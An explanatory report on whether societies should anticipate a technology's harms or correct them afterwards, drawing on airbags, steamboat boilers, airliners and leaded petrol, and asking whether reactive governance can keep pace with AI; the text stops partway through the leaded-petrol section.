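# Adapting to technological problems or anticipating them: when reactive governance works, and whether AI moves too fast for it

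## What is the difference between adapting to a technology's problems and anticipating them?

New technologies usually do some harm along with the good. *Anticipation* means predicting a harm and acting to prevent it. *Adaptation* means letting people use a technology and correcting its harms as they appear. Most countries have mostly adapted. Cars, for example, reached the public long before most of the rules that now govern their safety and exhaust. Artificial intelligence has reopened the question of whether adaptation is enough, because AI may change faster than institutions can correct its harms.

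Car airbags are a useful everyday example because they are a safety device that sometimes killed people. An airbag has to get between a person and the dashboard almost instantly, so it comes out with great force. It cushions someone sitting well back, but it can hit a small child close to the dashboard while it is still bursting out, and the blow can be fatal even in a minor collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, estimated that by November 1996 airbags had saved about 1,664 lives there. They had also killed at least 32 children, 19 drivers and one adult passenger in low-severity crashes.

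Parents adapted to this by seating more young children in the back. In cars with passenger airbags, the share of infants and toddlers riding there rose from about 70 percent in 1995 to about 90 percent in 1999, according to the crash records in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000). Some manufacturers had also begun to fit weaker airbags before any rule changed. *Reactive governance* is adaptation by institutions, such as regulators, courts, legislatures and markets, in response to observed harm. In 1997, for example, NHTSA changed its crash-test requirements so that manufacturers could reduce the force of their airbags.

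*Resilience* is a general capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, which people build in advance without aiming it at one predicted event. Ambulance crews and trauma surgeons, for example, are part of a country's resilience to car crashes. They can treat someone injured by an airbag or in a crash caused by a burst tyre, whether or not anyone foresaw that kind of accident.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky wrote in an Econlib article that anticipation works only if people know what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is and what would prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs much less foresight, but it requires large stocks of money, knowledge and organisation that people can use for any purpose. The Wildavskys count learning from past harm as part of resilience. This report calls that learning adaptation and treats it separately, because a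 country can have excellent hospitals and still learn nothing from its crashes. In *Searching for Safety*, Aaron Wildavsky argued that resilience was usually the better strategy, though he allowed for exceptions. Wildavsky and Weiner observed in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that most decisions are reactions to what has already happened, and that societies need to anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover.

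In practice, nearly every policy mixes anticipation with adaptation. By April 2000, NHTSA's investigators had confirmed 158 deaths from airbags. The following month, the agency required manufacturers to design future airbags that would pose less risk to small women and young children. The rule came too late for the 158 people who had died, but it also anticipated harm to children not yet born, which the agency could predict from the earlier deaths.

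Much official foresight relies on precedent. A regulator studies one set of accidents and writes a rule to prevent the next set, which will probably resemble the first. Harms without precedent are far harder to foresee, and most disputes over anticipation are about them.

Correctly anticipating a problem can also achieve little. NHTSA warned parents about child seats in cars with airbags in 1991, two years before it confirmed the first death of a child. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) quotes a safety campaigner who said that 78 percent of parents still thought in 1996 that children of eight or under could safely ride in front of a passenger airbag.

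### The response loop

Responding to a harm takes several steps: detecting it, finding its cause, choosing a remedy, carrying it out, and correcting the remedy if it turns out to be wrong. Together these steps make up the *response loop*. In *The Public Management of Risk*, an article on risk and public administration, the political scientist Martin Lodge argues that any system of control needs a goal, information about what is going on, and some means of changing behaviour, and that a system lacking one of these cannot do its job. The response loop shows when each is needed.

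Regulators can detect a harm only if it is visible. Airbag deaths were fairly visible, because people want an explanation when a child dies in a slow collision. NHTSA's crash investigators could look into such cases, and they confirmed the first death in 1991. If airbags had instead caused a slight rise in some common illness twenty years later, they would have had nothing to investigate.

The harm must then have a traceable cause. At first the victims seemed to have little in common. They included infants in rear-facing seats, short women at the wheel, and older children without seat belts who were thrown forward by hard braking. The investigators worked out that all of them had been very close to the airbag when it began to inflate, and that height, age and sex mattered only because they affected how close a person was. The remedies were therefore to move people back and to make the bag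 inflate less forcefully.

A decision needs someone with the authority to make it, and usually someone willing to accept a drawback. *An Overview of Frontal Air Bag Performance* (2008) describes the worry that weaker airbags might protect adults without seat belts less well in severe crashes. NHTSA had the legal power to decide. It asked for comments in November 1995 and announced a plan a year later.

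A government with the authority to fix a problem can still be slow to act, as it was with reversing cameras in the United States. Drivers using all three mirrors cannot see the area directly behind a car, and more than 200 people a year were dying in the country when vehicles backed over them. In 2008 Congress told the Department of Transportation to write a standard within three years. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted four times between 2011 and 2013 that the administration announced a delay. The department issued the rule in 2014 and gave manufacturers until May 2018 to comply fully (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Rear Visibility; Final Rule*, 2014). The cause of the deaths was clear throughout, and most of the delay came while the government was deciding on the rule.

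Once an agency has decided on a rule, it has to enforce it, which is easier for new cars than for old ones because a limited number of companies make new cars and the agency can test them. By the end of the 1996 model year, manufacturers had produced about 56 million vehicles with airbags for the US market, and a design rule for future models could not change those. NHTSA had to rely on weaker measures for them. It let dealers and repair shops install on-off switches for owners who obtained its permission (Occupational Health & Safety, *NHTSA Extending Air Bag Deactivation Rule*, 2012), and it joined carmakers, insurers and safety groups in a campaign to get children into the back seat. The campaign seems to have worked well, since by 2002 only 18 percent of parents thought the front seat was safe for young children. Even so, nearly 90 percent of the more than 290 deaths that NHTSA attributes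 to frontal airbags since 1990 occurred in vehicles built before 1998.

The last step is to correct the remedy, which requires somebody to keep watching after the rule takes effect. The 1997 change let manufacturers test protection for unbelted occupants on a sled that imitates a crash, instead of driving the car into a barrier, so they could weaken airbags quickly. Over their first 27 months on the road, cars of the 1998 model year had an airbag death rate 66 percent lower than cars of the two previous model years, although NHTSA credits part of the fall to changes in where people sat and how they used seat belts. The agency still considered the sled test inadequate for the long run, and its 2000 rule replaced it with a barrier crash test.

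The *response lag* is the time from the first harm to a remedy that works. If the 1998 models count as the first remedy that worked, the lag for airbags was six or seven years from the first confirmed death. Whether that is fast depends on how quickly the harm is growing. Manufacturers were putting more than a million cars with passenger airbags on the road each month, and a safety council's spokesman, Chuck Hurley, recalled a projection that child deaths would double every year until they reached several hundred annually. By 2000 the number of such cars had tripled, but the response had been fast enough to prevent the projected rise in deaths. Just Auto, relaying a *New York Times* report, put that year's child deaths at about 18. As of June 2012, NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in cars of model year 2004 or later.

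### Collingridge's dilemma

The 56 million cars are a small example of a general problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about those effects, present or future, and are able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

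Collingridge's own example was the car, as Croy (1996) relates in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see those effects, but societies had arranged themselves around the car. Collingridge called this *entrenchment*: other technologies come to depend on a technology, so changing it means changing many of them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that change also becomes politically harder, because groups with an interest in keeping a technology as it is form once it is in wide use.

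The same article argues that the dilemma has exceptions, since the record of the past forty years shows that societies can control some technologies. One reason is that a new technology often does damage in a familiar way. Regulators can know a good deal about the risks of a new engine from the start, for example, because they already understand the chemistry of its exhaust. They may still act late. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and this late cleanup was possible only because the environment did not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

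Collingridge advised people deciding about a young technology to make choices that are easy to correct, or in his word *corrigible*, rather than rely on better forecasting. He held that they lack even a full list of what might happen, so they cannot sensibly calculate which option has the best expected result. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and costs little to fix.

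Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), write that in practice this favours keeping several technical options open and building many small units rather than a few huge ones. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and his examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. The airbag rule of 2000 happens to follow his advice in one respect. NHTSA was unsure how severe one of the new crash tests should be, so it chose the lower of two proposed speeds, issued that part of the rule as an interim measure and planned several years of data collection before a final decision.

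The philosopher Marvin Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If an engineer in 1908 could not foresee smog, he could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy concludes that Collingridge needs the foresight he rejects, and proposes a weaker rule that some versions of a technology under development should always be easy to correct.

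The objection has merit, but Collingridge's advice partly answers it. Where the cost of correction is unknown, he recommended choosing options with low fixed costs. An engineer can often judge how large, expensive and slow to build a project is before anyone knows what harm it will do. But deciding how much benefit to give up for flexibility does seem to require some prediction.

### Three terms from the policy debate

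The *precautionary principle* holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible damage. San Francisco wrote roughly this version into law in 2003. A stronger version reverses the burden of proof by prohibiting an activity until someone has shown that it does not cause a particular harm.

*Permissionless innovation* is the opposite default. People may try out new technologies without asking for approval first, and the authorities deal with problems if they arise.

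The *pacing problem* is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. People who agree that the gap exists can disagree about what to do. In *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?* (The Dispatch, 2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that as the gap widens for AI, lawmakers would often do better to wait than to hurry.

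### The question that AI raises

Regulators had six or seven years to deal with the problems of airbags, and airbags changed little in that time. Some researchers expect AI to bring decades of technological change within a few years. If they are right, regulators might still be tracing the cause of one harm when several others appear, some perhaps irreversible. Can reactive governance work at that speed, and if not, what could people prepare without knowing which problem will come?

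## Why might adaptation be the better default?

The fullest case for adaptation is Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wildavsky accepted that new technologies hurt people, but argued that nobody can usually tell in advance which choice is safe, so a society has to find out by trying things and fixing what goes wrong. The sociologist James Short, who reviewed the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), notes that Wildavsky wanted governments to judge a technology by its net benefit rather than by whether it does any harm. Airbags would pass that test, since they saved far more people than they killed.

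### Wildavsky's argument

Experts can think of far more dangers than will ever occur, and Wildavsky held that they cannot tell which of these "hypothesized dangers" will turn out to be real. *Carrying the Fire*, Hidden Cove's essay on the book, quotes the passage. *Risks in the Modern World*, an article from the free-market advocacy group CEI, reports that he also thought many serious dangers, perhaps most, come as surprises. If he was right on both counts, a government that guards against every danger experts can think of will waste much of its money and still fail to prevent much of the harm.

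Trying things out produces some of the missing knowledge. Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, in the week of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that the first models of anything are rarely reliable, and that they improve because people use them and find the faults. Airbag investigators, for instance, learned from real crashes that distance from the bag was the deciding factor. The letter's title was his name for the opposite policy, which lets people try something new only if they can guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Nobody can guarantee that, so he thought the policy would stop almost everything new, and he was certain it would have stopped the steam engine.

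Stopping a new technology also leaves old dangers in place. Food irradiation, which kills bacteria in meat and other foods, may be an example. The United States withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after a review found ill effects in animals that had eaten irradiated food. The Food and Drug Administration gave no new approvals until the early 1980s. International reviews have since found irradiated food safe for consumers, and in the meantime people kept catching infections that irradiation might have prevented. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, that cleaner food factories could also have prevented many of these infections.

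A precaution can create a new danger, because the same thing often does both good and harm. Nitrites in cured meat prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal kind of food poisoning, but in the body they can help to form chemicals that cause cancer. A ban would have lowered the risk of cancer but raised the risk of botulism. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead reduced the amount of nitrite in bacon and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the formation of the cancer-causing chemicals. The department was still anticipating harm, since it acted on chemistry and not on a count of victims, but its measure was mild and adjustable. Wildavsky's argument is much stronger against bans than against measures like this.

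Finally, Wildavsky argued that economic growth is itself a safety measure, since money and skill help against almost any danger. Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety* cites a calculation that a 15 percent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as well as removing every hazard from his workplace. Aaron Wildavsky also compared two earthquakes of similar size. The 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed few people, while the 1972 earthquake in Managua, in much poorer Nicaragua, killed thousands.

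This evidence is weaker than it looks. California's earthquake building codes, a specific defence against a predicted danger, may explain part of the difference. Healthy people also tend to earn more, so the link between income and survival exists partly because health raises income. Short adds that rich countries became healthier partly because their governments monitored public health and looked for hazards before the victims were obvious. Wealth surely helps, but rich countries have spent a good deal of it on anticipation.

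### Ten hazards and one budget

A calculation with invented numbers shows how general resources can be the better purchase. Suppose a country has $100 million to spend on safety over the next ten years. Its experts have named ten hazards, each with a one in ten chance of occurring in that time and killing 100 people, so on average these hazards will kill 100 people. On average, two disasters that nobody has thought of will also occur, and each will kill 100 people. If the country spends nothing, it can expect 300 deaths.

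Suppose a country has $100 million to prepare for disasters that would otherwise kill 300 people on average, 100 of them in ten hazards it can name and 200 in hazards it hasn't foreseen. It could spend $10 million on a specific defence against each named hazard. If each defence prevents 90 percent of the deaths from its own hazard and none from any other, the ten together save 90 lives on average. The country could instead spend the whole $100 million on ambulances, hospitals and emergency staff. If these save only 40 percent of the people who would otherwise die, but do so in any disaster, they save 120 lives on average, because they also help when something unforeseen happens.

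General capacity saves more lives than the specific defences only if the country should expect more than 1.25 unforeseen disasters in the decade. If there were none, general capacity would save 40 lives, compared with 90 for the defences.

The best choice also depends on how bad the worst hazard is. Suppose one of the ten would kill 10,000 people and put the hospitals out of action. General capacity would save nobody from that hazard, while a defence against it would save 900 lives on average. The country would then save the most lives by spending $10 million on that defence and the remaining $90 million on general capacity. If the hospitals' effectiveness falls in proportion to their budget, this plan saves about 1,004 lives, compared with 981 for ten specific defences and 116 for general capacity alone.

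### When Wildavsky would anticipate

Wildavsky recommended a similar mixture. In his 1979 letter he proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the others as they arose. In *Searching for Safety* he made the choice depend on how predictable a danger is and how much people know about what to do. Short summarises the scheme, which has four combinations:

| | People know what to do | People do not know what to do |
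|---|---|---|
| **Danger is predictable** | Anticipation | More resilience, less anticipation |
| **Danger is unpredictable** | More resilience, less anticipation | Resilience |

Anticipation is the better strategy only in the top left cell. Airbags were in that cell by 2000, when NHTSA knew which passengers were at risk and how to protect them. In the other cells, Wildavsky thought preventive measures were too likely to do harm themselves or use up money that could have saved lives elsewhere.

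The American swine flu programme of 1976, which Hansen and Tickner describe, belongs in the bottom left cell because doctors had a remedy but could not predict the danger. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The strain was similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Many scientists feared an epidemic the following winter, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time the government suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December there were reports of 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths, and it was more common among vaccinated people.

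One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, which would have been the more resilient plan. Some of his colleagues reportedly decided that the vaccine would then reach people too late. They had some reason to worry, since in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began. Storing a remedy is useful only if people can distribute it faster than the harm spreads.

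Wildavsky also made an exception for harms a society could not recover from. He and Weiner applied it to a society with institutions so discredited, or surroundings so precarious, that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe.

A related limit applies to what Wildavsky called the *rule of sacrifice*, the idea that a whole system stays safe because its parts are free to take risks and sometimes fail. If ten companies make ten kinds of battery and one kind catches fire, the other nine companies can carry on and learn from the failure. But he recognised that backups work only when they fail independently of what they back up. If all ten companies bought the same faulty component, having ten suppliers would help little.

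### Thierer's version for AI

The policy analyst Adam Thierer has applied Wildavsky's argument to digital technology. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that permissionless innovation should be the default for AI. Developers change their software constantly, so he expects them to find and correct faults. He also thinks most failures will be mundane and hard to foresee, so a rule written in advance may forbid harmless uses and overlook harmful ones. Such rules also tend to persist, and Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated. He would rely mainly on after-the-fact remedies, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

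Thierer would allow strict controls in advance, but would reserve the most extreme ones for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life and limb. He thinks autonomous weapons already meet this test, and that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may too.

If the test is read literally, any one of those conditions is enough, so the exception is quite wide. Someone who expects advanced AI to cause a catastrophe could accept Thierer's test and still ask for strict controls. They would disagree with Thierer mainly about evidence. Thierer wants critics to prove a risk with a cost-benefit analysis, which is very hard to do for a harm that has never happened.

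AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) uses the rule of sacrifice to defend open-source AI, which people can download and modify. The idea is presumably that separate users will run into different problems and everyone will learn from them. That seems reasonable for faults that affect only one user, but less convincing for a dangerous capability. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and some of the harm could be irreversible.

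### Are warnings usually false?

Wildavsky's case depends heavily on the claim that most predicted dangers are not real. Defenders of precaution made the best-known attempt to test a similar claim. While preparing an earlier report, the European Environment Agency's editors had asked industry representatives for cases in which governments took precautions that proved unnecessary, and received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and relevant websites, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm, most of them from four works, including a 1995 book by Wildavsky.

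Only four cases qualified as false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the risk did not exist. Reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization took priority as evidence, followed by national reviews, and journal articles counted only if there were no reviews.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
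|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution involved trading one risk for another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other false alarms involved food irradiation, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra corn because officials expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest.

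Hansen and Tickner sampled warnings that people had complained about, so their figure of about 5 percent does not estimate the share of all warnings that are false. If scientists disproved a warning before anyone acted on it, nobody had much reason to complain, so it is unlikely to be among the 88. Warnings that everyone now accepts are probably missing too. The sample is still good evidence that critics of regulation often chose bad examples.

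The number of false alarms also depends heavily on how cases are classified. Hansen and Tickner were studying regulation, so they had good reason to set aside alarms on which no regulator acted. But to test Wildavsky's claim about prediction, false warnings should count even if they led to no law. Fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism, for example, reduced vaccination in the United Kingdom, though large studies have found no link. The 32 uncertain cases are a bigger problem, because it is very difficult to show that something is harmless. If all of these and all 11 unregulated alarms proved groundless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, or just over half the list.

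Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raised a different objection to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007) by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner. He argued that its criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Some entries in the later list do look odd, such as monosodium glutamate, which it classes as a real risk although the Food and Drug Administration regards this flavouring as generally safe.

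Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may be rare partly because regulators already demand a lot of evidence before they act. This seems plausible, but it limits what we can conclude about precaution from their result. A government that acted on weaker evidence would presumably respond to more false alarms than the governments in their sample did.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a sample that suits the question better. He took 31 public warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which another author had collected in a 1977 book, and judged them with decades of hindsight. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he found 18 valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. People may therefore be able to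 tell good warnings from bad ones better than Wildavsky supposed.

Mazur's sample is small and covers only warnings that reached the public. Wildavsky had in mind a much longer list of every danger an expert might imagine, and most of those probably do come to nothing. Neither study can test Wildavsky's other claim, that many real dangers are surprises, because a collection of warnings leaves out dangers nobody warned about.

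A precaution can be worth taking against something that probably will not happen, so even a high rate of false alarms is not enough to condemn precaution. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for swine flu vaccine. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of the loss from a similar pandemic, the money would have been well spent as long as the chance of one was above about 7 percent. Lawsuits over side effects later roughly doubled the programme's cost, which would raise that threshold to about 14 percent.

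### Who pays for the errors?

The people harmed by an error are often not the people who chose to take the risk. Wildavsky wrote that "pioneers pay the costs of premature development", which fits an inventor who loses his savings on a bad design better than it fits a child killed by an airbag. Later passengers were safer because investigators learned from such deaths, but the children had not agreed to the risk.

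Wildavsky denied that his rule of sacrifice requires particular people to give up their lives or limbs for everyone else. He also argued that precautions harm people too. If a country rejects nuclear power and pays more for energy, he wrote, poor people suffer most, in their health as well as their income. No policy avoids risk altogether, so he thought the proper question was who should bear which risks.

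Short replies that Wildavsky hardly tries to answer that question, because he adds up benefits and harms across a whole society and says little about who receives them. People who may suffer from others' mistakes are unlikely to be satisfied with a promise of vague future benefits. Short also doubts that organisations can be trusted to learn as the argument requires, since companies and governments often cut corners to save money in the short term. In 1981 an electrical fire in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, spread toxic soot through the building and into the streets. The fire code required sealed ventilation shafts near rooms like the one where the fire began, which would have contained the soot, but New York State had exempted itself.

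Compensation can shift some of the losses back to whoever ran the trial. After the swine flu programme, the federal government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid out $83 million. Wildavsky thought that American courts had made damages too easy to win, because they increasingly held defendants liable without proof of negligence. He argued that the resulting insurance costs and unnecessary medical tests used up money that could have made people safer. He may have been right about the waste, but his position is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. A company that does not have to pay for accidental harm has less reason to learn from it, and the victims bear the losses even though the lessons mostly benefit other people.

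## How well did earlier technologies get fixed after the harm appeared?

Wildavsky's argument assumes that people learn from harm and correct it before it has done too much damage. The speed of correction varies widely. Engineers and regulators have fixed fatal faults in airliners within two to five years, while the world took almost a century to stop burning leaded petrol. The problems with American steamboats and with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer took a length of time in between to fix.

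### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. In June 1816 a boiler on the *Washington* blew up near Marietta, Ohio, and scalded nearly all of the crew, some of them fatally, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention and Technology. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions had killed about 3,270 people in the United States by 1848.

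Boiler explosions were obvious, but people argued for decades about what caused them. Some thought the water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which blew up. Others thought water added to an overheated boiler flashed into steam. In 1830, after an explosion killed about 60 people on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis, the Treasury Secretary paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. It was the first time the federal government had paid for private research. The institute's researchers built test boilers and blew some of them up in a quarry. They disproved both theories and found that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler just as violently as a sudden one.

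Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain that the pump feeding water to the boilers ran off the boat's main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. The fires kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. A separately driven pump, which boatmen called the "doctor", solved the problem and came into wide use shortly before 1852.

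The institute finished its work in 1837, but the boiler report had a print run of only 500, and few people on the rivers knew about it. In 1849, a government report included long extracts and had a print run of 10,000. Researchers had therefore understood much of the problem more than ten years before most engineers could read about it.

Congress dropped a steamboat safety bill in 1824 and passed its first steamboat safety law only in July 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed well over 100 people. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and “The Democracy”*, explains why that law failed. Owners needed a certificate of inspection, but they paid the inspector themselves, and the law did not define a sound boiler. A captain could visit several ports and choose the most lenient inspector. Otherwise Congress relied mainly on the courts, but juries would not convict a careless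 engineer of manslaughter. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and six of those nine defendants escaped all or part of their penalty.

Some of the new rules may have made boats more dangerous. The law required engineers to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which in some conditions could apparently set off an explosion. It also required iron rods or chains between the wheel and the rudder instead of the usual hemp rope, which could burn through. The iron made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped this requirement in 1843.

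The law of 1852 created what became the Steamboat Inspection Service, the first permanent organisation in the United States to carry out the whole response loop for steamboats. Its inspectors received a salary, so they no longer competed for fees. Every year they tested each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which could reveal a weak boiler before it exploded under steam. They also licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke their licences. A board of nine supervising inspectors collected reports on accidents and revised its rules in response.

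Steamboat deaths on the western rivers fell after the 1852 law, but probably by less than the inspectors' figures suggest. The inspectors counted 315 deaths in the first five years under the law and put the total for the previous five years at 1,571. But the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors found. If newspapers exaggerated as much before 1852, deaths fell from about 800 to 315. Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* gives a similar figure for the earlier period, more than 700 deaths between 1847 and 1852.

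John Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the standard history, treats the episode as one in which the market failed and government regulation gradually put things right. Langlois and his colleagues tested this by estimating how far people travelled on the western rivers each year. Averaging their yearly figures shows that boilers were becoming safer long before 1852:

| Period | Explosions per 100 million miles travelled by one person |
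|---|---|
| 1830–1839 | 2.7 |
| 1840–1849 | 1.0 |
| 1850–1852 | 0.8 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.2 |

The paper found no measurable effect of the 1838 law but a clear effect of the 1852 one. From 1853 to 1860, the explosion rate was a little over a third of the rate projected from the earlier trend. But the gap narrowed over those years, so the law probably brought forward some improvements that boatmen would have made anyway. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper is an unpublished first draft that projects eight years ahead from 27 years of erratic data.

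By 1860 explosions were no longer the main danger. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* counted 474 deaths that year, of which explosions caused 80. But inspection still had serious gaps. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which was legally allowed to carry 376 passengers, left Vicksburg with more than 2,400 people on board and a boiler that had been hastily repaired. It exploded near Memphis and killed perhaps 1,800. In 1871 Congress extended the inspection service's authority to almost all steam vessels and put one official in charge of it.

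If the 1852 law was the first remedy that clearly worked, the response took 36 years. This may slightly undervalue the engineers' improvements, which had been saving lives for years. But the inspections did not depend on any discovery made after 1837, so at least 15 years of the delay were due to slow publication and slow politics.

### Airliners

The British Comet, the world's first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline stopped flying its Comets and altered several parts that might have been at fault. It resumed flights on 23 March, although nobody knew what had caused the crash. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

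Engineers at Farnborough in England then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out to imitate the change in air pressure on each flight. The cabin burst from metal fatigue after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, with cracks spreading from the corner of a window. The manufacturer, de Havilland, had anticipated fatigue and tested part of a cabin for it before the crashes, and that part had lasted at least 16,000 cycles. But its engineers had already subjected the same part to unusually high pressure, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue, so the test overestimated how long a cabin would last.

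A redesigned Comet began carrying passengers in October 1958, less than five years after the Elba crash. Boeing's first jet airliner, the 707, entered service the same month, and its designers had been able to use what the British had learned, which is how Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice is supposed to work.

Investigators have studied most serious airline crashes in a similar way, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators use the findings to change aircraft and retrain pilots. Flying has become much safer as a result. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates the risk by dividing the number of passengers who board flights by the number who die. In *Airline Safety* (2019), he calls deaths per mile a "troubled statistic" because most crashes happen around take-off and landing, so a long flight is not much more dangerous than a short one.

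An airline passenger's risk of dying fell by a factor of about 39 between 1968–1977 and 2018–2022, halving roughly every nine years. In 1968–1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. According to MIT News, the rate improved to one per 750,000 in 1978–1987, one per 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007. It then improved to one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to Fortune (2025).

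These figures end before 2025, when a collision near Washington killed 67 people and an Air India crash killed 260. They also don't show the large differences between countries. According to newmobility.news (2024), Barnett mainly credits technology, such as systems that prevent collisions, but warns that further improvement is not guaranteed.

As crashes have become rarer, the industry has had to learn more from tests and near misses. Before regulators approve a new airliner, its manufacturer has to show that the structure can carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, that the engines can cope with bird strikes, and that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. Much of this is anticipation,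 but engineers often know what to test because of earlier crashes.

Even this system can respond badly to a clear warning. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. One faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, sent instructions to pilots within ten days. In December, its own analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency still let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

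Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a corrected version in November 2020, 25 months after the first crash, which is a short lag by historical standards. But investigators had most of the explanation after the first crash, so grounding the aircraft then would have saved everyone who died in the second.

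### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol was almost the opposite case, because its worst effects were hard to see. The ancient Romans already knew that lead could cause madness and death, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when some of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

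In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant making the additive for leaded petrol, and dozens more fell ill. The US Surgeon General held a conference the following May. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly warned there that poisoning among the public would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

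An official committee then examined drivers and garage workers for a few months. It found no good grounds for a ban but advised the government to keep studying the question as leaded petrol spread. The government largely left this research to the industry. Lead, car and oil companies funded the University of Cincinnati laboratory that produced most of it for about four decades. The laboratory's director, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead occurred naturally in the body and did no harm below a certain level, and anyone who disagreed had to prove otherwise.

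That proof was very hard to produce. A small amount of lead slightly impairs a child's brain, but a doctor can't tell how clever a particular child would have been without it. Nearly everyone was breathing the same exhaust, so researchers had few unexposed people to compare with. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as they naturally would. If so, the people Kehoe had treated as "normal" were already contaminated.

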